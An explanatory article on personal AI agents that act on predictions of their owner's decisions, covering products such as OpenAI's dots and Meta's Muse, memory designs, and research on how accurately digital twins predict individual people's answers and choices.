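# Personal AI agents that act on predictions of what their owner would decide

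## What these agents do and where the idea came from

A personal agent is an AI system with access to a person's accounts that acts on behalf of that person, its owner, by doing things such as sending email, arranging meetings or buying things. A chatbot that only gives advice is not a personal agent. No owner can give instructions for every situation in advance, so an agent that works unattended will eventually face a decision its instructions don't cover. It can then stop and ask, or it can estimate what the owner would choose and act on that estimate, called the predicted decision.

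A hydrologist gets an email from a former colleague inviting her to join a panel about flood insurance. The panel is on a Thursday evening three weeks away, and the colleague needs an answer by Wednesday. Her calendar is free that night, and over the past year she accepted most such requests from people she knew. But in October she wrote to her sister that she wanted fewer evenings away from home, and she has a book due in the spring. She hasn't told her agent anything about the panel.

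An instruction-following agent shows her the email, waits for her to say "say no, but warmly", and then writes the refusal. A predicting agent estimates what she would answer if she dealt with the email herself, concludes that she would probably accept, and accepts. A goal-pursuing agent works out what she is trying to achieve, decides that the book matters most, and declines because the panel would take a day away from her writing. The last two agents can send opposite replies from the same evidence because people often agree to things that get in the way of what they say they want.

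The three also differ in how the hydrologist can check them for failures. She can check an instruction-following agent against what she told it to do. She can check a predicting agent against the answer she would have given, if she works out what that answer is. A goal-pursuing agent is much harder to check, because she would have to know what would have happened if it had acted differently, and she may not have one settled set of goals to judge the results against.

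Products on sale blend the three. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched personal agents called dots on 29 September 2026. In *OpenAI connects the Dots*, the technology journalist Casey Newton (2026) described using one that day to turn down a request to go on a radio show. This is close to the hydrologist's case, except that Newton had a conflict and had already decided to refuse when he gave the dot the task. The dot did not have to predict whether he would go. At most it had to guess how he would word the email, and almost any instruction leaves an agent to guess details like that.

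### The working cycle

A predicting agent starts from a record of its owner's sent mail, calendar entries, purchases, conversations with the agent, and any corrections she has made. From this record it builds an owner model, which is whatever the agent stores or learns about the owner to predict her decisions. The owner model may be a page of notes or a set of numerical weights. When an invitation arrives, for example, the agent uses the invitation and the owner model to predict what she would decide, preferably with a probability attached.

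Next the agent must choose whether to act or ask, and the probability is only part of that decision. A mistaken acceptance leads to an awkward apology, but a mistaken bank transfer may do much more harm, and every question takes some of the attention the owner hoped to save. If the agent acts, it sends the reply and adds an entry to the calendar. The reply and the owner's response to it then become part of the record, and the next prediction is based partly on both.

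The record can become incomplete or misleading at two points in this cycle. First, some of the owner's decisions never enter it. If the hydrologist refused a dozen invitations in person or by leaving emails unanswered, the record contains neither the refusals nor her reasons. Second, the agent's own actions enter the record. In her mailbox, an acceptance the agent sent looks exactly like one she wrote, so unless the software labels the agent's actions, the agent will later treat its own guess as evidence of her preferences. If she doesn't object to the reply, she may have approved of it or may never have seen it.

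### Four ways to build an owner model

The simplest method is to give a language model an interview with the owner, without changing the model itself. Someone interviews the owner about her work, family, money and habits, then puts the transcript in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The prompt then describes a new situation and asks what she would do. Researchers build many of their digital twins this way. A digital twin is a language model set up with data about one real person and tested on whether it answers as that person does. Unlike a log of clicks, an interview can capture the owner's reasons. However, it also captures her beliefs about herself, which may be wrong, and it covers only what the interviewer thought to ask.

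A second method stores many short notes or passages and fetches a few when needed. In a common design, the software turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the incoming email, finds the notes whose numbers are closest, and puts those into the prompt. For the invitation, it would fetch notes about earlier panels and exchanges with the colleague. It could easily miss the letter to the sister, which mentions neither panels nor insurance, and then predict wrongly even though the decisive fact was stored. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for personal agents, adds that such memories never cover everything, that preferences vary with context, and that people's behaviour may itself be inconsistent.

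Fine-tuning changes the model itself: a developer continues training a language model on the owner's own text and choices. Each training example pairs a situation x with the owner's actual response o, and training adjusts the model's weights to increase the total of log p(o | x), the log-probability the model assigns to those responses. The model can learn habits that the owner never put into words. But she cannot read what the weights encode about her or delete a single item, as she could with a list of notes, and if she changes her mind, the model will not reflect it until the next round of training. Her email also contains far more evidence of her style than of her decisions, since a two-hundred-word message may contain a single yes or no.

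The fourth method writes the preferences down as numbers. An explicit preference model gives each option a a utility u(a), a score for how much the owner values it, and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard conversion is the logit choice formula, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for studying choices such as how commuters travel:

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b.

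The number β sets how reliably the owner picks the option with the highest score. At β = 0 the owner is equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows the owner becomes almost certain to pick the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the hydrologist's record yields weights of +1.5 for a topic in her field, +0.7 for a host she knows, −1.0 for a lost evening, and −1.8 for the trouble of asking the host to move the date. Accepting then scores 1.5 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 1.2, asking for a daytime slot scores 1.5 + 0.7 − 1.8 = 0.4, and declining scores 0. With β = 1, the three exponentials are 3.32, 1.49 and 1, which add up to 5.81. The model therefore predicts a 57% chance that she accepts, 26% that she asks for another time, and 17% that she declines. With β = 2, the same scores give 77%, 16% and 7%. Now suppose she has already given up one evening that week and minds losing the second twice as much. The score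 for accepting drops to 0.2, and at β = 1 she is most likely to ask for another time (40%), while the chance that she accepts falls to 33%.

The weights can't be observed directly, so the software searches for the values that make the owner's recorded choices most probable. It cannot distinguish a large β from large utilities, because the formula contains only their product. Analysts therefore usually fix β at 1 and let the weights set the scale. A few dozen past invitations may be enough to estimate three or four weights roughly, but far too few to estimate fifty.

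The owner can read an explicit model and object to it, for example if she thinks that −1.0 understates how much she minds losing an evening. Its best-known defect is how it handles similar options. If the host also offers a video link, which she values exactly as much as attending in person, the formula gives 36% to each way of accepting, and the chance that she declines falls from 17% to 11%. But someone who did not want to do the panel at all would be unlikely to accept just because there was a second way of doing it. A person or program also has to list the options and their features before the formula can be applied. Language models are good at this, so a designer could have one read the email and list the options, then use the explicit model to weigh them.

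### How OpenAI's memory system rewrites what it stores

ChatGPT's memory is an owner model built from stored notes, and OpenAI has rebuilt it twice since its release in April 2024. The first version, called saved memories, wrote notes only during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI now compares using it to talking with someone who jots down a few things and forgets the rest. Over time, the notes also became wrong or irrelevant.

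In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming, which goes through past conversations and curates memories without being asked. At that stage dreaming supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI concedes that it "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The current system, Dreaming V3, followed on 4 June 2026. *ChatGPT 記憶功能的更穩固基礎* (2026), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's announcement, attributes the change to problems with staleness, accuracy and scale that the company met while serving hundreds of millions of users over several years.

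ChatGPT's new memory system keeps a running description of the user, while the old one kept a list of facts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which the software derives from conversations and revises in the background. When a user comes home from a trip, the profile should change so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants in the city she has left. The revisions are also meant to deal with contradictions, which accumulated in the old list. Users can inspect and steer the profile on a settings page called Memory Summary, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*.

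OpenAI judges the system by whether it carries useful context into later chats, follows stated preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. The second aim comes closest to decisions, but OpenAI's example is a user who has said that she is vegetarian, and honouring that takes memory and very little prediction. None of the three aims requires predicting how someone would decide a matter she has never discussed, such as the panel. The prose format also carries a risk, because a summary keeps the conclusion but not the occasions behind it. "Accepts invitations from former colleagues" may be a fair summary of last year and still leave out that almost all of those events were in the daytime.

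### From email assistants to language-model agents

In a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, the MIT Media Lab computer scientist Pattie Maes described software that learns to act by watching its user. Her learning interface agents ran alongside an ordinary email program and observed whether the user read each message at once, deleted it, forwarded it or filed it in a particular folder. The agent stored each situation with the action the user took. When a new message arrived, it found the most similar stored situations and predicted that the user would do the same again. It acted on its own only when its confidence passed a threshold the user had set.

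Maes offered this as an alternative to two older approaches. In one, users wrote their own rules, which few had the patience or skill to do. In the other, an engineer built knowledge of the task into the program beforehand, which took a lot of work and wasn't tailored to any particular user. A learning agent needed neither. It could also take corrections, learn from examples the user made up for it, and consult other users' agents while it had little data on its own user. This design already had the full working cycle of today's agents. The problem was manageable because email programs of the time offered only a few things to do with a message.

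Maes's group also built Ringo, a program that recommended music by matching each listener with others of similar taste. Recommender systems of this kind brought the prediction of individual choices to a very large public. They use the ratings, clicks and purchases of a person, and of similar people, to estimate which film, song or product that person will pick. They usually show the user a list to choose from rather than acting on the prediction. Their records cover a huge number of choices among displayed items but contain almost nothing about other kinds of decisions, such as saying no to a friend.

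With language models, agents are no longer limited to a short menu of actions. A system that can read an email in ordinary prose and write the reply can, in principle, handle a message in any way its owner could. In November 2023 Bill Gates forecast assistants with a rich understanding of their users' lives, and Newton attributes the delay that followed to the assistants' short memories, inability to learn and lack of basic capabilities. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operated its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives as sample requests a briefing on upcoming client meetings and the purchase of ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. Both are tasks with a defined end. The agents of 2026 persist between conversations, keep a memory of their owner, and look for work without being told to.

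### Dots and Muse

A dot is an agent in ChatGPT with its own computer in the cloud. Riley (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, that it can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. With permission, it can also work on the owner's laptop. The reviewer John Voorhees (2026) found, in *OpenAI’s Dots*, that a new dot could use only its own virtual machine at first, and asked for access to other tools one at a time as tasks required them. Owners can message or phone their dot, or reach it in workplace chat programs such as Slack.

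At first, only subscribers to certain business plans and to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, could have a dot. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). According to Keverenge (2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), dots will soon get email addresses, so an owner can copy one into an email thread as she would a human assistant.

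Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It too runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and it works through connected apps and a browser that stays open between tasks. Most uses are free, with subscriptions for heavy users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, and Newton expects that some team at Meta will soon have the job of maximizing the number of transactions. Earning money on each purchase would give Meta a reason to prefer an agent that leans towards predicting that its owner would buy.

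The potential audience for dots is very large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though this figure does not show how many of them run an agent.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots, the company's assistants, will "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the owner asks. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch page, goes further and says that a dot learns, with time, the owner's preferences, her way of thinking and the quality of work she expects. At the launch event, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and a chief of staff does decide things in the boss's place.

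The examples in circulation are more modest. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; his dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. In an example from OpenAI, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Both rely on the prediction that the owner would want the money, which is one of the easiest to make about anyone. Watching for apartments that fit the owner's budget and tastes requires a more detailed model of the owner, but in that case the dot only draws up a shortlist.

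When a dot looks for work on its own initiative, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a file. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot asks before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software, and that owners can add rules about what it may do and when it needs permission. When a dot shops, the owner reviews the items and the total, picks the card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) adds that OpenAI wants its agents to eventually have more control. Muse also asks before it sends a message or makes a purchase, according to Wu and colleagues.

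So both products are mainly instruction-following agents with a good memory. They use prediction to choose what to bring to the owner's attention and to carry out tasks the way she would, but they mostly leave the decision itself to her. OpenAI's own LifeVal evaluation fits this reading, since it covers tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, which an agent can complete perfectly without predicting any contested choice. Neither the safeguards nor the published tests cover a case where a dot has to answer the hydrologist's invitation unaided.

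### The "Avatar Intelligence" proposal

Wu and colleagues, mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, want agents to take on that kind of decision. Their November 2026 proposal describes "avatars", persistent agents that represent a person's goals, values and constraints across tasks. An avatar should decide as its user would, whereas most existing personalisation only matches the user's preferred style. In one scenario, a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. The avatar first looks for a later departure, and consults the user only if neither commitment can move.

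They lay out the route in four levels:

- **L0:** the agent automates fragments of a task, and the user remains involved in both the work and the decisions.
- **L1:** the agent runs longer workflows while the user steers the key decisions.
- **L2:** the agent takes over routine decisions, and the user steps in at a small number of checkpoints.
- **L3:** the agent handles both work and decisions within an agreed domain, and the user audits afterwards, resolves disputes and updates the policy.

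An agent can be at different levels in different domains, and at every level the user can revise the goals or withdraw the delegation. Wu and colleagues describe dots, Muse and similar products as moving from L1 to L2.

Their owner model has two parts, a description z of fairly stable traits such as values, decision style and attitude to risk, and a store K of the person's particular knowledge and experience. Like fine-tuning, training aims to raise the expected log-probability of the user's observed behaviour, but it must also keep a measure of inconsistency across contexts below a set limit. This limit should stop the system from learning unrelated sets of habits for the office and for home. Wu and colleagues accept that people may behave inconsistently, but they leave the limit's drawback for such people largely unexamined. If an owner is inconsistent, a model forced to be consistent will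 predict some of her decisions worse than one free to copy the inconsistency. It begins to describe someone more coherent than the owner, and so moves from predicting her decisions towards pursuing goals on her behalf.

They also propose a score, the Agentic Oversight Index, equal to U − λP. U is the value of the agent's work after running costs, mapped to the range from −1 to 1. P is the human effort of supervising the agent, divided by the effort of doing the task without it, and λ is the weight on that effort. If U is 0.76 and λ is 0.5, an agent that needs a fifth of the original effort to supervise scores 0.66. If supervision takes one and a half times the original effort, the score falls to about 0.01, and the owner gains almost nothing over doing the job herself. The index counts supervision effort, which task-completion scores leave out. An agent also scores higher when it asks fewer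 questions, so harm from a wrong, unreviewed decision lowers the score only if it is included in U, and the owner may not learn of that harm for months.

Every level above L1 depends on what Wu and colleagues call intent predictability, the agent's ability to reliably anticipate the action the user intends in a given context, without instructions at every step. They present it as a requirement for future systems and do not measure how close any current system comes to it.

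## How well a model can predict one person's decisions

Most of the evidence on how well software can predict one person's choices comes from tests of digital twins. Some researchers report that twins match people's answers almost as well as people match their own earlier answers, while others report that twins barely distinguish one person from another. Both findings are correct, and in one case they concern the same twins. They differ largely because the researchers scored the twins differently.

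### Normalised accuracy

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her test-retest consistency is 80%. If her digital twin matches 68 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 68% and its normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. Dividing by her consistency adjusts the twin's score for how often her own answers change.

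An agent with this score would get 32 of her 100 decisions wrong, not the 15 that the score might suggest. Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose she would say yes to a certain question on nine days out of ten. Two of her answers would then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a twin that always predicts yes would be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 0.90/0.82, or about 110%.

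The same reasoning gives the best score any twin could reach. If the woman is certain about 60 of the questions and her answers to the other 40 are effectively coin tosses, she repeats 80% of her answers and a perfect twin matches 80% of them. If she wavers slightly and equally on all 100, she still repeats 80%, but a perfect twin matches about 89%. Her consistency is therefore only a rough guide to how predictable she is.

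Predictions on a numerical scale should get partial credit for being close. The usual formula divides the distance between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. If the woman chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chooses 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This is generous, because even random answers are often fairly close to the right one.

### High accuracy without knowledge of the person

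If 90% of people say yes to a question, a program that predicts yes for everyone is 90% accurate without using any information about the individuals. If those people repeat 95% of their own answers, the program's normalised accuracy is about 95% (90/95). If nine out of ten people in the hydrologist's position would accept the flood insurance panel, an agent that always accepts would decide correctly for those nine, but it would commit the tenth to every evening event she wanted to avoid. Its errors all fall on people who differ from the majority, who have the most to gain from an owner model.

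Correlation measures how well predictions track the differences between people. For a single question, researchers compare each person's answer with their digital twin's and calculate how closely the two vary together across people, from −1 to 1. If a program predicts the same answer for everyone, there is no variation to correlate, and researchers count the result as 0.

Correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted answers are at the right level. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins that know only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with more information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second pair puts the two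 people in the right order. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which customers are more likely to buy, but an agent's owner needs the agent to predict her own answer correctly.

Correlations between a twin's predictions and people's actual answers are much higher when calculated across one person's answers to many questions than across many people's answers to one question. Almost everyone rates certain statements high and others low, so a model that has learned this general pattern will make predictions that correlate with any one person's answers. Only the correlation across people measures whether the twin can tell them apart.

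### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and spoke about 6,500 words on average. To avoid tailoring the interview to their tests, the researchers used a script that sociologists had written for another project. It began by asking for the person's life story, and the AI interviewer added its own follow-up questions. The researchers then gave each twin its participant's full transcript.

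Those tests included a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games played for real money, five experiments from published social science, and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Participants took the same tests again two weeks later. On the survey, the twins matched 68.85% of participants' answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. Twins that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure.

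The twins' normalised accuracy fell only to 79% when a random four-fifths of the interview transcript was removed. It was 83% when bullet-point summaries replaced the transcripts, so nearly all the useful information was in the facts people gave rather than in their wording.

The researchers have since reworked the analysis twice. An intermediate version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* put normalised accuracy at 83% for twins built from interviews, 82% for twins built from survey answers and 86% for both together, against 74% for demographics alone. The revision of November 2026 uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and drops 27 survey questions that resembled questions in the interview. It also includes the result of giving everyone the commonest answer:

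| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program with no information about anyone has a normalised accuracy of 75%, and demographics add only one point. Before normalisation, the range that matters is 59.3% to 79.5%. Twins built from interviews alone cover half of that range, and twins built from interviews and survey answers cover two-thirds, so they contain a good deal of information about particular people.

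Some of the gain comes from looking up answers in the interviews. According to Park and colleagues, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten outright in their interviews, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An agent with access to years of email could make many such inferences.

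Twins built from interviews no longer clearly outperform twins built from questionnaire answers. In 2024, the questionnaire twins reached only 76%, but that comparison covered 100 people and withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the revision, which withholds fewer answers, the two kinds of twin perform equally well. This helps designers, since few owners would sit through a two-hour interview.

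Predictions were much worse for the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share or whether to trust another player. The researchers measured how far each prediction was from the real choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for twins with demographics alone and 0.29 for twins with both the interview and the survey answers. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for more accurate predictions, but the interview and survey answers did not improve them.

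Park and colleagues found that the twins' choices came closer to maximizing earnings than the participants' choices did. They suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when money and reputation are at stake. This result matters more than the survey scores for an agent that will spend its owner's money. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

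### The same twins on familiar and new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that anyone can use to build and test twins. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans each answered over 500 questions in four sessions that took almost two and a half hours in total. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers on demographics, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences, then had it predict that person's answers to 88 other questions. Forty of these asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price, and the rest came from classic experiments on errors of judgement.

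The twins were 71.72% accurate, and the participants' retest accuracy was 81.72%. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. Random answers were 59.17% accurate, so the twins closed 56% of the gap between random and retest accuracy.

Some of the twins' mistakes occurred because the model could not set aside what it had learned in training. One question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that would kill 10% of those affected. About 45% of the participants refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. In another task, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, compared with about one in ten participants. Someone who wanted advice might welcome that knowledge, but it leads to poor predictions of what she would do unaided.

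Newer models have not done much better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the same 17 tasks and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026.

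Peng and colleagues went back to 1,784 of the same participants with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies, meaning that they put their outcomes and main measure on record before analysing the results. Much of the material was unpublished, so the model could not have met it in training. They also compared the twins with simpler alternatives:

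| Information given | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Compared with 14 demographic facts, hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The answers did raise the correlation between predicted and actual responses, but only to about 0.2, roughly the correlation between height and intelligence. The digital twins therefore explain about 4% of the differences between people (0.2 squared).

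Still, the twins reached that correlation without seeing anyone's answer to the question being predicted. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, estimates that a conventional machine-learning program would need answers from about 180 other people to do as well. No such answers exist for an invitation that only the hydrologist has received.

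### Five distortions

In a later exploratory analysis, Peng and colleagues identified five ways the twins misrepresented people. The most general is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too much alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than the participants' did. Their answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). The person's record moved the predictions in roughly the right direction, but not far enough.

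Twins given the full record also differed by only 0.132 from twins given only demographics. The researchers call this pattern stereotyping. An agent with this fault would treat the hydrologist largely as a typical woman of her age, education and politics, even with her letter to her sister on file.

Accuracy also varied between groups, a distortion called representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious attendance. Some of this variation may arise because some groups answer less consistently than others. In the revised interview study, Park and colleagues found that the accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

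Across the 19 studies, the twins showed a consistent ideological bias. Their answers expressed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for health care, and more comfort with technology. They also showed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An agent with this bias could easily accept a website's tracking terms that its owner would have refused.

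The last distortion, hyper-rationality, covers the kind of error that Toubia and colleagues had noticed. The twins showed near-perfect knowledge where participants did not. They also failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third product changes how people choose between the other two. The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic test but not at all in an unpublished one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data described the classic experiment and that the model reproduced the expected result. Tests based on well-known experiments can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

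### How much of a person's individuality the twins capture

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared digital twins with a simple baseline on four public datasets. The baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average answer of everyone else, scored higher than the twins on all four. On the 88 questions from Twin-2K-500, the baseline scored 75.6 and the twins 72.7. On the 19 later studies, the baseline scored 76.9 and the twins 75.8. Results were similar on the other two datasets, one of American election surveys and the other a large collection of social science experiments.

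To find out what the twins were missing, the researchers split each answer into parts. Suppose a survey asks how willing people are to give up an evening for a professional event, from 0 to 100. The average is 50, and the hydrologist answers 20, a deviation of −30. Suppose also that her answers run 5 points below average on questions of every kind, and that if she answered this one many times, her answers would average 26. Her deviation then breaks down as follows:

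−30 = −5 (person signal) − 19 (person-by-item signal) − 6 (noise)

The person signal is a person's general tendency to give high or low answers. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of their response to a particular question. It includes the effects of traits such as caution, because a trait raises some answers and lowers others. Noise is the part of the response that changes from one occasion to the next.

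Separating signal from noise requires repeat answers from the same people to the same questions, and only Twin-2K-500 had these. Across 49 of its questions, the person signal made up 6.4% of the variation in deviations, the person-by-item signal 54.8%, and noise 38.8%. Most of the variation between people was therefore stable, and about 90% of that stable variation was specific to the question.

The twins recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person's own answer from about four weeks earlier recovered 58%, and fell short of 100% only because that answer was itself noisy. If the hydrologist answered the same kind of invitation last month, that reply probably predicts her next one far better than a long description of her character would. But as Ahn and colleagues point out, a stand-in for a specific person also has to answer questions that person has never faced.

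Two teams fine-tuned models on participants' answers, and both models recovered less of the person-by-item signal than the versions without fine-tuning. One of the fine-tuned models came closer to the human spread of answers, but it did not match the added variety to the right people. A model trained on 170 studies explained 7.57% of individual deviations in those studies but only 0.73% in 40 new ones, where a model without fine-tuning explained 1.77%. Park and colleagues had better results when they trained a model on the same personality questions they were testing. Fine-tuning therefore looks more promising for decisions the owner makes repeatedly than for new kinds of decision.

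The simple method the twins were compared with needs other people's answers to the same question. An agent answering a private email has no such answers, so an owner should not hold the comparison too strongly against the twins. A language model's estimate of what most people would do is useful in that situation, but it isn't knowledge of the owner. A product that scores well because of that estimate has not shown that it can learn anyone's preferences.

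### Why the findings seem to disagree

Using digital twins of the same people, built from the same records, Toubia and colleagues reported a normalised accuracy of 88% and Peng and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.2. These results are compatible because predictions near the average can raise accuracy without raising the correlation across people. When Ahn and colleagues recalculated normalised accuracy for the original test, the twins scored 89.0%, while predicting the average answer for everyone scored 92.6%. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' 2024 correlations look much higher than 0.2 partly because they were calculated across each person's answers rather than across people.

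Differences in scoring don't fully explain why the interview twins beat guessing the most common answer by ten points, while the Twin-2K-500 twins did worse than predicting the average. A better model seems unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-4o matched 68.85% of survey answers using the interviews in 2024, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 69.4% two years later on a slightly different set of questions.

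A likelier reason is how closely the record relates to the questions. People who tell their life story talk about work, religion, family and politics, and the General Social Survey asks about the same things. The Twin-2K-500 twins had personality scores and reasoning tests, but had to predict reactions to unusual experiments. Several other results fit this explanation. In the interview study, the same model predicted the same people's attitudes well but their choices in the games poorly. Ahn and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 twins recovered far more individual signal on ten questions about public policy than on the rest. Zhang and Ma found that the most relevant part of the record predicted personality answers nearly as well as the whole record.

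This evidence doesn't settle whether the records lack the information needed for better predictions or the models fail to use it. A mailbox contains far more about its owner than any questionnaire, so personal agents should do better than twins if the problem is missing information, but the additional data won't help much if the models fail to use what they have.

For now, an agent's predictions will probably be best where its owner's past decisions closely resemble the new one. The hydrologist's replies to thirty earlier invitations are good evidence of how she would answer the thirty-first, but very weak evidence of whether she would lend money to her brother.

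### From answers to actions

An agent has to predict what its owner would do, and survey answers are only a stand-in for that. The results from the economic games already suggest that behaviour is harder to predict than survey answers. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real people's first clicks in website tasks with clicks from a language model. On most measures, simulating participants one at a time gave less realistic results than using a single "mega-persona" for the whole group. The average gap between the simulated individuals' clicks and the real ones was 0.58, on a measure where 0 means identical patterns and 1 means no overlap. On the multiple-choice questions, simulated and real answers agreed only in the few cases where nearly all the real participants agreed with each other. The surveys revealed the same weakness, with the model doing best where differences between individuals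 mattered least.

Online shopping allows a stricter test because shops record every step. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Yuxuan Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on records of 31,865 real online shopping sessions with 230,965 actions. Given the session so far, a model had to predict the shopper's next action. Prompted models, including versions of Claude and DeepSeek, matched about 12% of the actions, and a small model fine-tuned on shopping data matched about 17%.

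These scores are less bad than they look, because a shopping page offers dozens of possible actions, many of them equally sensible, and nobody can repeat the session with the same shopper to measure how consistent she is. An agent that buys a kettle for its owner also doesn't need to reproduce her clicks, as long as it buys one she would have chosen. The models in that study are also well behind those of late 2026. But the result is a reason not to trust a simulation just because it looks plausible, since a sensible sequence of clicks may not match how any particular person shops.

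Writing like a person is a separate skill from predicting their decisions. *TwinVoice* (Du et al., 2025) tested it in public posts, private conversations and the speech of fictional characters. It scored models on content, such as consistent opinions and recall of past events, and on style, such as word choice, tone and sentence structure. Even advanced models fell well short of the human baseline, and they were particularly weak at sentence structure and recall. An agent can get either the style or the content right and still fail at the other. If it declines a request in the hydrologist's exact tone when she wanted to accept, the familiar tone may make the mistake harder for her colleague to spot.

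### Two human yardsticks

Human inconsistency was a problem for recommender systems long before digital twins existed. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films several times. Two ratings of one film by the same person typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars on a five-star scale, measured as a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large differences.

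This inconsistency sets a minimum error for any recommender. Suppose a person's ratings of a film scatter around her settled opinion with a standard deviation of σ. Two of those ratings typically differ by σ√2, because both contain noise. A perfect recommender would predict her settled opinion, so its typical error would be σ. Dividing the measured differences by √2 gives a minimum error of about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. The program that won the Netflix Prize in 2009, a contest to predict film ratings, had an error of about 0.86 stars. The films and viewers were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large part of the remaining error was inconsistency that no program could have removed.

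A person may decide the same question differently on different days, which makes a personal agent's errors hard to count. If the owner complains about one predicted decision in five, she may be objecting to choices she would have made herself on another day. Neither she nor the developer can tell from the complaints alone. A fair trial would have to present some decisions to her twice to measure how often her own answers change.

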